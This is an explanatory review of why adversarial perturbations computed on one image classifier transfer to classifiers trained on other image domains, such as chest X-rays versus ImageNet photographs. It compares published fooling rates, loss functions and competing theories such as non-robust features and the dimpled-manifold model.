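# Why adversarial perturbations transfer across image domains: shared filters, spatial frequency and texture

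## What cross-domain transfer means

Cross-domain transfer occurs when a small change to a picture, computed using one image classifier, causes errors in another classifier trained on a very different kind of picture. For example, a change computed using a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays can cause errors in a network that names everyday objects. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) first reported the effect, and researchers have since proposed several explanations for it.

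### Classifiers, perturbations and the budget

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. A computer stores a colour picture as numbers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for every possible label, then returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, over many labelled examples until the right label usually scores highest. Most of the research uses ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

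An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a classifier give a different answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single number in the picture may change. With a budget of 10, about 4% of the 0–255 range, a pixel from a grey wall with the values (120, 118, 115) could become (130, 108, 125), a faint tint that hardly anyone would notice. The perturbation works because all 150,528 numbers in the picture can change at once, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's error.

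Finding those directions takes calculus. For a picture x with the correct label y, the classifier f has a loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

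Later attacks repeat the step many times, changing the image less each time. Most cross-domain experiments use a perturbation budget of 10, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, adopts 16 as common practice. Results obtained with different budgets are not comparable.

### Surrogate and target

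Computing a gradient requires the classifier's weights, which an outsider seldom has. Outsiders therefore usually compute the perturbation on an available network, the surrogate model, and then try it on the network of interest, the target model (Wang and colleagues call this the "victim model"). If the perturbation also fools the target model, it has transferred.

Adversarial perturbations often fail to transfer, even between networks trained on the same photographs. Wang and colleagues ran a repeated-step gradient attack on ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, which then misclassified 99.6% of the perturbed pictures. VGG-16, an older network of the same general type, misclassified 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a different design, misclassified only 7.5%.

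### One perturbation for all pictures, or a network that makes them

The gradient attack computes a new perturbation for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built theirs by going through 10,000 training photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern failed to change a photograph's label, they computed the smallest further change that would, added it to the pattern, and shrank the result to fit the budget. At a budget of 10, the finished pattern changed the labels that CaffeNet gave to 93.3% of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. For VGG-16 the figure was 78.3%.

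Most cross-domain work uses a perturbation generator, a network that takes in a picture and puts out another picture of the same size. Nothing in the generator itself keeps the output close to the original, so a clipping step follows:

$$x' = \min\big(x + \varepsilon,\ \max(G(x),\ x - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Here G(x) is the generator's raw output. If a value in the original picture is 120 and the budget is 10, clipping lowers an output of 200 to 130, raises an output of 30 to 110, and leaves an output of 115 unchanged. A final clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.

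To train the generator, the experimenter passes the original and the clipped picture through a frozen surrogate, measures how far the surrogate's response has shifted, and adjusts only the generator's weights to enlarge the shift. After training, the generator can perturb a new picture in a single pass without the surrogate, and the picture can come from any domain, including ones absent from the generator's training. This makes generators well suited to studying cross-domain transfer. It also means that the generator's training pictures can differ from the target's, in addition to any difference between the surrogate and the target.

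### Filters, feature maps and layers

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which consist of layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 by 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in its middle column and 1 in its right column gives 0 over a flat grey patch. It gives 3 × (90 − 50) = 120 over a vertical edge with pixel values of 50 on the left and 90 on the right. The grid of outputs from all positions is called a feature map, and this one shows where the picture has vertical edges.

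Small changes add up in the same filter. Lowering the left column of the flat patch by 10 and raising the right column by 10 increases the response from 0 to 60, half the response to the real edge, though a person would see almost nothing there.

Each later layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer before it, until the network outputs label scores. Layers are called early, middle or late according to their position between input and output. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, computed the input pattern that most excites each of various filters. Filters in early layers responded to colours and edges, those in middle layers to textures and similar patterns, and those in late layers to parts of objects, which depend more on the task.

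The boundary between low-level and mid-level layers is loose, and the papers label layers inconsistently. Nakka and Salzmann call the layer they attack in VGG-16 "mid-level". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, call theirs "low-level", although it is just one convolution earlier, about halfway up the network's thirteen convolutional layers. Both can be called middle layers. Both teams train their generators with a feature-disruption objective, meaning the generator learns to alter the chosen layer's feature maps without regard to the final label.

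### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. In a photograph of a zebra under a clear sky, the sky is low frequency because it brightens slowly towards the horizon. The stripes are middle frequency because they alternate every few dozen pixels, and the mane hairs and blades of grass are high frequency because they change from one pixel to the next. Blurring the photograph removes the hairs first, then the stripes, and barely changes the sky.

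The discrete Fourier transform makes this exact. It rewrites a picture as a sum of regular light-and-dark waves. For a picture of H rows and W columns, with brightness b(r, c) at row r and column c, the strength of each wave is the size of

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\sum_{c=0}^{W-1} b(r,c)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ur}{H} + \frac{vc}{W}\right)}$$

where u counts the wave's full cycles from top to bottom and v its cycles from left to right. In a picture 224 pixels wide the finest wave has 112 cycles across, with one column light and the next dark. The transform loses nothing, so an experimenter can delete a range of frequencies, a frequency band, and rebuild the picture from the rest. A perturbation is itself a grid of numbers, so the transform applies to it as well and shows in which bands its strength lies.

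### What can differ between computing a perturbation and testing it

A domain is a kind of image together with its classification task. The usual test domains differ a good deal. Zhang and colleagues list SVHN, which has 32 by 32 pixel photographs of house numbers in ten classes, and CUB-200-2011, which has 448 by 448 photographs of 200 bird species. They also found that pixel values spread about twice as widely in ImageNet as in SVHN. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) tests on SVHN, CUB-200-2011 and five other collections, including cars and aircraft.

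Three things can separate the making of a perturbation from its test: the images on which the generator trains, the data on which the surrogate trained, and the data and labels of the target. Papers that report "cross-domain" results do not always change the same ones. Nakka and Salzmann run their experiments through a graded series of settings, and Zhang and colleagues add one that goes the other way, out from ImageNet:

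| Setting | Generator's training images | Surrogate's training data | Target's data and labels | Fully cross-domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard black-box | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | No |
| Strict black-box | Comics, paintings or chest X-rays | ImageNet | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | No |
| Extreme black-box | Comics, paintings or chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Yes |
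| Outward from ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet | Birds, cars, aircraft, house numbers and others | Yes |

An attack is "black-box" if the attacker cannot look inside the target network, and "white-box" if the network's weights are known. Transfer is fully cross-domain when neither the generator's images nor the surrogate's training data come from the target's domain. The strict setting is not fully cross-domain because its surrogate was trained on the target's own photographs and labels, and that information reaches the generator through the surrogate's weights.

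The surrogate's training data matter a great deal. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings with a perturbation budget of 10 and tested them on an ImageNet-trained VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. The perturbations changed 85.88% of the labels when the surrogate was an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, but 47.12% when it was ChexNet, a pneumonia-detection network. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so the gap is not purely an effect of data. Still, a transfer rate from paintings to ImageNet is hard to interpret without knowing which surrogate was used.

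*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of forged media, makes a similar distinction. It sorts attacks into four cases by whether attacker and defender share a dataset and whether they share an architecture. In all four, the task is to classify media as real or fake. Transfer between X-rays and everyday objects also changes the task, and the surrogate's labels may not correspond to any of the target's.

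### Two measures, and noise as the yardstick

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original label was correct. Accuracy after attack is the share of perturbed images that the target still classifies correctly, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

An invented example shows how the fooling rate differs from accuracy after attack. A classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. After the perturbation, 30 of those 80 get a wrong label. Of the 20 that were already wrong, 5 change to a different wrong label and 2 change to the right one. The fooling rate is 37%, since 37 labels changed, while accuracy after attack is 80 − 30 + 2 = 52%. Neither number can be calculated from the other, and accuracy after attack has to be compared with accuracy on clean images. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the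 target for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, starts at 96.03%, and the one for CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, starts at 74.27%. An accuracy of 70% after attack would be a large drop for SVHN and a small one for CIFAR-100.

Terminology also varies. Wang and colleagues report an "attack success rate", the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies, which would be 48% in the invented case. It equals the fooling rate only if the target classified every unperturbed test image correctly. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use "fooling rate" for that same share of errors in their glossary, but later use it for the fraction of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Cross-domain papers since Zhang and colleagues often report accuracy after attack, as *NAT* (2025)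 does for its tests on birds, cars and aircraft.

Whatever the measure, any disturbance of the same size would do some of the damage. Classifiers lose accuracy on grainy pictures, and anyone can add random grain without a surrogate. So to count as transferring, a computed perturbation must do more harm than random noise of equal size. Within a single domain, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal perturbation on CaffeNet with random patterns of the same overall length (the square root of the summed squares of all changes). The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, compared with 10% for the random patterns.

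A perturbation learned in one image domain can change only slightly more labels in another domain than random noise does. Naseer and colleagues found that Gaussian noise at a budget of 10 changed 18.06% of the labels that ResNet-50 gives to ImageNet photographs, while a generator trained on chest X-rays against ChexNet changed 22.00%. At a budget of 32, their X-ray generator reached 88.12% on VGG-19, but noise alone changed 61.07%.

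Random noise can be smaller overall than an attack with the same per-value limit. Noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 has a root-mean-square change of about 5.8, whereas an attack that pushes every value to its limit changes each by 10. A fair comparison matches both the largest change and the overall length (L2 norm).

### Candidate explanations

Networks trained on different images may develop similar filters in their early and middle layers, so a pattern that disrupts one network's feature maps also disrupts the other's. The similarity may instead be inherited, because many specialised classifiers start from weights trained on ImageNet and keep much of them through fine-tuning, the continued training on a new task. Networks may also be sensitive to the same bands of spatial frequency, whatever their task. Convolutional networks may rely on texture, classifying by surface pattern when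 it conflicts with shape, which would make them vulnerable to any perturbation that adds a false texture to the image.

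## How much transfer has been measured

At a perturbation budget of 10, published fooling rates for cross-domain perturbations range from about 20%, a little above the rate for random noise, to more than 99%. The highest rates come from attacks in which only the generator's training images came from outside the target domain. The lowest come from attacks in which the surrogate model was also trained outside that domain.

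### The 2019 attack and its loss function

Naseer and colleagues call their frozen surrogate the discriminator, a term from generative adversarial networks, where the discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones. Theirs stays fixed and only scores the clean and perturbed images. They trained the generator on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays or ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Paintings have no ImageNet labels, but the classifier's prediction for the clean image can serve as the label y.

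Earlier generators learned to maximise the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If a′ₖ is the classifier's raw score for class k on the perturbed picture, that loss is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the label y, so the loss grows as that probability shrinks. Naseer and colleagues replaced every score with the change in that score, where aₖ is the score on the clean picture. The result is their relativistic cross-entropy:

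$$\mathrm{RCE} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a clean photograph of a dog the scores 10 for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for fox. The generator's perturbation changes these to 6, 7 and 2, so the classifier now labels the photograph a cat. The ordinary loss is 1.32, and the relativistic loss, computed from the score changes of −4, +3 and 0, is 7.05. Suppose the classifier already mistakes a second dog photograph for a cat, with clean scores of 6, 7 and 2. Before any perturbation, the ordinary loss is already 1.32, while the relativistic loss is 1.10, its value for no change in a three-class problem. Unlike the relativistic loss, the ordinary loss is therefore as high for an error the classifier already made as for one the generator caused.

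The relativistic loss also gives the generator more to learn from. The gradient of either loss with respect to the dog score is the fraction inside its logarithm minus 1. For the first photograph, before any perturbation, the ordinary fraction is 0.997 and the gradient is −0.003, almost nothing. The relativistic fraction is 1/3, which makes the gradient −0.67, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would be −0.999. Writing p for the ordinary fraction and r for the relativistic one,

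$$\frac{1}{p} = 1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{a'_k - a'_y}, \qquad \frac{1}{r} = 1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{a'_k - a'_y}\, e^{a_y - a_k}$$

If y had the highest score on the clean picture, every extra factor on the right is greater than 1, so r is smaller than p and the relativistic gradient is larger in magnitude. Naseer and colleagues claim the same advantage for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, but the relativistic gradient can be smaller for those. For the second dog photograph, the ordinary gradient is −0.73 and the relativistic gradient is −0.67.

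Larger gradients explain why the attack is stronger on the surrogate, but they do not by themselves explain why it transfers to a different network trained on different pictures. Naseer and colleagues suggest that it transfers because a generator that learns from the difference between clean and perturbed responses picks up a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of picture.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained two generators on paintings against an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, one with each loss, and tested them on four other ImageNet networks at a perturbation budget of 10. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121. They also split ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes, trained networks from scratch on each half, and found that the relativistic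 loss transferred better to the classes the surrogate was not trained on. In both experiments the surrogate and the target were trained on everyday photographs, so the results show that the relativistic loss makes a better attack, but not that the signal is independent of domain.

### Where the 99% comes from

Naseer and colleagues report in their abstract that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled ImageNet classifiers at rates up to about 99%, with a perturbation budget of 10. In their tables, only generators trained on paintings, comics or ImageNet photographs reached such rates, always with an ImageNet-trained surrogate. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 changed 99.58% of the labels from VGG-16 itself, 98.97% from the closely related VGG-19, and 47.90% from ResNet-152.

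The choice of images used to train the generator made surprisingly little difference. With the same VGG-16 surrogate, training on comics gave 58.18% on ResNet-152, compared with 52.64% for photographs from ImageNet, the target's domain. An attacker who has a classifier trained on the target's data can therefore do without the data. This matters for security, but it is weak evidence on whether classifiers from different domains share a weakness, because the surrogate was trained on the target's domain.

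The fully cross-domain test replaced the surrogate with ChexNet, the pneumonia detector, which is a DenseNet-121. The targets were still ImageNet networks. At a budget of 10 the fooling rates were:

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
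| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

An attack built with X-ray images and the X-ray classifier ChexNet took nothing directly from ImageNet, though ChexNet had started from ImageNet weights. The perturbation lowered VGG-19's accuracy 17 points more than noise did. On the other two networks the difference was 4 points or less, and ResNet-50 still classified 67.72% of the pictures correctly, compared with 70.74% under noise. DenseNet-121 was the least affected of the three, although it has the same architecture as ChexNet, so shared architecture alone did not produce much transfer.

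With the same surrogate, trained only on X-rays, generators trained on paintings or comics did 6 to 12 points better than generators trained on X-rays. Transfer therefore depends partly on the generator's training images.

The 88% in the paper's conclusion is the VGG-19 result for X-ray images, mislabeled there as VGG-16. It was measured at a budget of 32, an eighth of the brightness range. The conclusion's 72%, for comics on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, was also measured at that budget, where noise alone changed 47% and 40% of the labels. The attack changed far more labels than noise did, but a perturbation this large is more than barely visible.

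### Separating the images from the surrogate

Nakka and Salzmann tested enough combinations to vary the generator's images and the surrogate's training data separately. They report results for their own attack on a middle layer and for two attacks on the classifier's final output: the relativistic method of Naseer and colleagues, and GAP, an earlier generator method that uses ordinary cross-entropy.

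The cleanest comparison takes DenseNet-121 as the surrogate throughout, trained either on ImageNet or on chest X-rays, with generators trained on either paintings or X-rays. The targets are four ImageNet networks of other designs: VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet. DenseNet-121 itself has to stay out of the average, since for the ImageNet surrogate it would be an attack on the same network. For the middle-layer attack with an ImageNet surrogate and paintings, the four fooling rates are 96.2%, 90.9%, 76.0% and 91.7%, which average 88.7%. The other averages, all at a budget of 10, follow in the same way:

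| Surrogate's training data | Generator's images | Middle-layer attack | Relativistic loss | Ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Paintings | 88.7% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | X-rays | 50.6% | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| X-rays | Paintings | 68.9% | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| X-rays | X-rays | 59.2% | 36.0% | 37.6% |

In these tests, the generator's images affect transfer to ImageNet networks more than the surrogate does. With the middle-layer attack, keeping the ImageNet surrogate but switching from paintings to X-rays lowers transfer by 38 points, while keeping the paintings but switching to the X-ray surrogate lowers it by 20. The order is the same for the other two attacks.

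Nakka and Salzmann attribute the weakness of X-rays to their content. In a middle layer of DenseNet-121, paintings activate much the same filters as ImageNet photographs, but X-rays activate different ones. The number of images does not explain the weakness. There were eight times as many paintings as X-rays, but when Nakka and Salzmann cut the paintings to 10,000 and kept the X-ray surrogate, the average was 70.3%, slightly above the 68.9% for the full set.

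In the middle-layer column, a generator trained on X-rays does 9 points better with the X-ray surrogate than with the ImageNet surrogate, even though the targets are ImageNet networks. The most likely reason is that Nakka and Salzmann attacked different layers in the two surrogates, dense block 8 in the ImageNet one and dense block 12, which is closer to the output, in the X-ray one. Attacks on the final output involve no choice of layer, and there the two surrogates perform almost equally with X-ray images, at 36.3% and 36.0% for the relativistic loss and 37.9% and 37.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. Another possible reason is that X-ray images excite the middle filters of an X-ray network more strongly and so give the generator more to disrupt. Telling these explanations apart would require attacking both surrogates at the same layer.

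The table also gives some evidence against the "contrastive" explanation of the relativistic loss. If this loss taught the generator something independent of domain, its advantage over ordinary cross-entropy should be largest when the surrogate comes from another domain. With paintings, the two losses are level for the ImageNet surrogate, but ordinary cross-entropy is ahead by more than 8 points for the X-ray surrogate. Across all five targets and every image collection that Nakka and Salzmann tried with the X-ray surrogate, the relativistic loss averaged 50.0% and ordinary cross-entropy 59.0%.

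These numbers need some caution. Noise accounts for some of the 36% in the table, but Nakka and Salzmann give no rates for random noise on their targets. SqueezeNet, the most easily fooled of the four networks in most of these tests, also raises the average.

A larger worry is that the fully cross-domain figures agree poorly between laboratories. DenseNet-121 is the only target on which both groups tested the relativistic method with an X-ray surrogate at a budget of 10. Naseer and colleagues report 29.00% for paintings, 31.81% for comics and 20.53% for X-rays, while Nakka and Salzmann report 55.3%, 48.1% and 28.8%. Nakka and Salzmann tested on a sample of 5,000 ImageNet validation images and Naseer and colleagues on all 50,000, but a sample of 5,000 carries an error of about one point, far less than the 26-point gap for paintings. The two X-ray classifiers may have had different weights,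 or the generators different training settings.

The method's results vary much less with an ImageNet surrogate. For a generator trained on ImageNet photographs against ResNet-152 and tested on VGG-16, Naseer and colleagues found 95.40% and Nakka and Salzmann 96.8%. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu and colleagues measured 92.98% on 1,000 images. By contrast, the size of the transfer effect from X-rays is uncertain by a factor of nearly two, at least on DenseNet-121, and any explanation of it has to allow for that.

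### Object detectors and hardened networks

Perturbations also transfer from image classifiers to object detectors. Nakka and Salzmann tested their generators, with a perturbation budget of 16, on four versions of SSD, a detector that draws boxes around objects and names them. The detectors had been trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards boxes that are both correctly placed and correctly named. The four versions averaged 62.7 on clean images. Generators trained on comics against ImageNet classifiers reduced the average to 10.0, and generators trained on ImageNet photographs reduced it to 9.3. Here too, the domain of the generator's training images made little difference as long as the surrogate had been trained on ImageNet.

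Perturbations can transfer less well to classifiers that have been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images so that they learn to resist them. In Nakka and Salzmann's tests at a perturbation budget of 16, a generator trained against SqueezeNet raised the error of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by only 3.3 percentage points. That resistance comes with lower accuracy, since the network already misclassifies 53.7% of clean images.

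Naseer and colleagues saw a milder version of the same pattern. Their generator, trained on paintings against an ordinary Inception-v3, fooled ordinary networks on about 99% of images at a perturbation budget of 16. It fooled three adversarially trained networks on 65% to 75% of images, and more when they smoothed the perturbation first. As the generator trained for longer, transfer to ordinary networks rose and transfer to one adversarially trained network fell. They concluded that the two kinds of network rely on different features. Adversarial training removes much of what ordinary networks share that lets perturbations transfer between them.

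### Figures since 2025

Recent papers mostly test transfer from ImageNet to specialised classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares six generator methods on nine such classifiers, three for each subject, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. Two of the six methods date from 2024. FACL-Attack separates features by frequency, and PDCL-Attack uses extra guidance from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

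Their own method adds to existing ones. During training they keep a second copy of the generator, whose weights are a running average of the original's, and penalise the generator when its early layers drift from those of the averaged copy. This preserves the outlines of objects inside the generator, and they argue that later layers then concentrate the perturbation on the objects instead of scattering it over the background.

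| Attack | Average accuracy after attack |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 90.85% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 69.94% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 51.07% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | 49.91% |
| FACL-Attack | 44.05% |
| PDCL-Attack | 43.91% |
| Nakka and Salzmann's attack with the addition of Jeong and colleagues | 40.76% |

The last figure is the average of the results that Jeong and colleagues report for each subject; a summary table in the same preprint has 44.51%. The largest improvement between attacks, 19 to 20 points, is from the 2019 method to the two that attack a middle layer. Later refinements together add about 9 more.

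In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi get almost the same result with a different method. They train a separate generator for each of 40 chosen filters in VGG-16's middle layer, and the best single generator reduces the accuracy of the same kind of targets to 40.94%. Their abstract reports a more modest gain of 4% in fooling rate over earlier methods in cross-domain tests. Their figures for the older methods are within about a point of those of Jeong and colleagues. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Nakka and Alahi mostly reused generators released by the original researchers.

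They also report an accuracy of 17.97% when the attacker may try ten generators on each picture and 12.38% with all 40. These figures measure whether any of several attempts succeeds, not how well a single perturbation transfers. More attempts can lower accuracy but never raise it, and random noise would also do better with 40 tries than with one. The attacker must also be able to see the target's answers, which the single-perturbation setting does not allow.

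The results still depend heavily on the surrogate. All the figures in the table come from VGG-16. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the attack of Zhang and colleagues lowers the nine classifiers' average accuracy to 29.1%, and the addition that preserves object outlines lowers it further, to 21.2%. Changing the surrogate lowers accuracy by 22 points, more than all the refinements since 2021 did with VGG-16.

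These results don't replace the X-ray experiments, because the surrogates in the recent papers learned from ImageNet, which also contains birds, cars and aircraft. The drop from 91% to about 21% is the current size of the effect between a general collection of photographs and more specialised ones. For a surrogate that learned from medical images, the best evidence is still the two conflicting results from 2019 and 2021.

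The outward effect also depends steeply on the budget. Jeong and colleagues took the generator of Zhang and colleagues, trained at a budget of 10, and clipped its output to budgets from 2 to 16. Average accuracy on the nine classifiers was 90.15% at a budget of 2, close to the accuracy on clean images, and 87.35% at 4. It fell to 78.73% at 6, 64.95% at 8, 51.07% at 10 and 24.87% at 16. Their comparison leaves out random noise, so it is unclear from these results how much of the drop at the larger budgets any noise of the same size would have caused.

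## Why explanations of same-data transfer fall short

Most explanations of transfer assume that the surrogate and the target learned the same task from the same kind of image. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended classifiers, lists several: networks trained on the same task draw similar boundaries between classes, the directions that fool them overlap, and they learn the same fragile patterns. The assumption fit the effect researchers first wanted to explain. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that many images perturbed to fool one network also fooled networks trained from scratch on different images of the same classes. These explanations are incomplete when one network learned from X-rays and the other from photographs.

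### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace perturbations to patterns in the training data. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

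It is robust if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation v:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{v}\, y\,\varphi(x+v)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict an image's label, but a perturbation that barely changes the picture can reverse it. Networks use such features anyway because ordinary training rewards only accuracy.

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and a nine-class version of ImageNet. They chose a new class for each training picture, perturbed the picture until a trained ResNet-50 predicted that class, then relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a cat could therefore be labelled a deer. They trained a new classifier on the relabelled pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

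| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either collection. The last row is the strongest evidence because in that experiment every cat was labelled a deer and every deer a dog. A classifier that had learned from visible shapes would label cats as deer. The CIFAR-10 classifier gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the test photographs. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new classifier gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time and the right one 5.8% of the time.

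They infer that perturbations transfer because two networks trained on samples of the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features. To test this, they trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that did better on ordinary photographs after this training were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. This correlation covers only five architectures and one surrogate. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures because it responds to pixels in a similar way, whatever data it was trained on.

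The explanation also covers only some perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a classifier could not learn anything useful from them.

### What is missing when the datasets differ

A feature is useful only relative to a dataset, because the averages above are over one dataset's images and labels. A pattern that distinguishes pneumonia from healthy lungs may not correlate with any ImageNet label. Shared data therefore cannot explain why two networks learned the same feature if they have no training data in common.

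Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features. If a perturbation lowers a feature φ by 2, the score drops by 6 in a surrogate that gives φ a weight of 3, by 2 in a target that gives it a weight of 1, and not at all in a target that gives it no weight. The perturbation therefore transfers across domains only if the target also uses φ and the same pixel pattern lowers φ when added to the target's images.

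The target can use φ for different labels than the source does. It might use φ to tell corduroy from wool, for example, and an attack that only has to cause some error would still work. The explanation can therefore be kept by assuming that the same fragile patterns help predict labels in different datasets, even if the labels differ. The relabelling experiment gives no evidence for this, because its training and test pictures came from the same classes. Alternatively, the target may compute φ for reasons unrelated to its own data, such as its architecture or weights kept from earlier training. In that case, the target's data do not explain the transfer.

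Wang and colleagues write in their review that an attack across datasets must exploit weaknesses that do not depend on the data distribution. They cite ICE, a method that trains one surrogate to learn patterns that transfer across datasets. This approach is sensible for an attacker, but it does not explain why such patterns exist.

In Nakka and Salzmann's earlier X-ray experiments, changing the generator's images harmed transfer more than replacing an ImageNet surrogate with an X-ray one. This also fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation. If the surrogate's training data decided which features a perturbation attacks, replacing the surrogate should do the most harm.

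### Later replies

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small parts of visible ones, as the texture of a nose is part of a dog. They trained classifiers on relabelled pictures and tested them on pictures rebuilt to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Classifiers trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24% on nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance.

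A dog has many such small parts, so two networks can learn from the same photographs and rely on different parts. Springer and colleagues found signs of this. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures rebuilt from another standard network's features, and 79.9% of those rebuilt from the features of a network trained to resist very small perturbations. Perturbations computed on such networks also transferred better, especially when the aim was one particular wrong label. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the same advantage for adversarially trained surrogates and attributes it to their reliance on meaningful regions of the image.

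Cross-domain transfer is harder to explain if fragile features are pieces of the objects in a dataset. A network trained on X-rays would then have learned pieces of lungs, which are of little use for recognising dogs.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rival explanation of the relabelling result that does not rely on non-robust features. Suppose natural images lie near a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and training bends the boundary between two classes so that it runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. A perturbation moves a cat down by 2ε or a guacamole up by 2ε, which takes it across the boundary. After relabelling, the new network is trained on "guacamoles" 2ε below the original cats and "cats" 2ε above the original guacamoles. If its boundary again passes ε from its training points, that boundary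 runs ε below the original cats and ε above the original guacamoles, as the old one did, so the new network classifies ordinary photographs correctly.

This explanation also depends on shared images. Two networks share perturbations if they bend their boundaries the same way around the same images. A network trained on X-rays bends its boundary around X-rays, and the explanation would need a further assumption to connect that boundary with the one around photographs.

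### A theorem for classifiers that agree

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a transfer result that does not depend on features or architecture. They assume that a function g turns d random numbers z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into an image g(z). The function is smooth, meaning that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most ω(t).

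Let f and h be two classifiers that give different labels to at most a share δ of the images, and let no class's share plus δ exceed one half. Then for at least the following share of images, a single perturbation of length η or less changes both labels:

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

If ω(t) = Lt and η = 2L, the share is at least 83% minus 2δ, so two classifiers that disagree on 5% of images share a perturbation for at least 73% of all images. The perturbation can be small. For example, when L is 1, d is 1,000 and the images are scaled to match z, a typical image has length about 32 and the perturbation has length 2.

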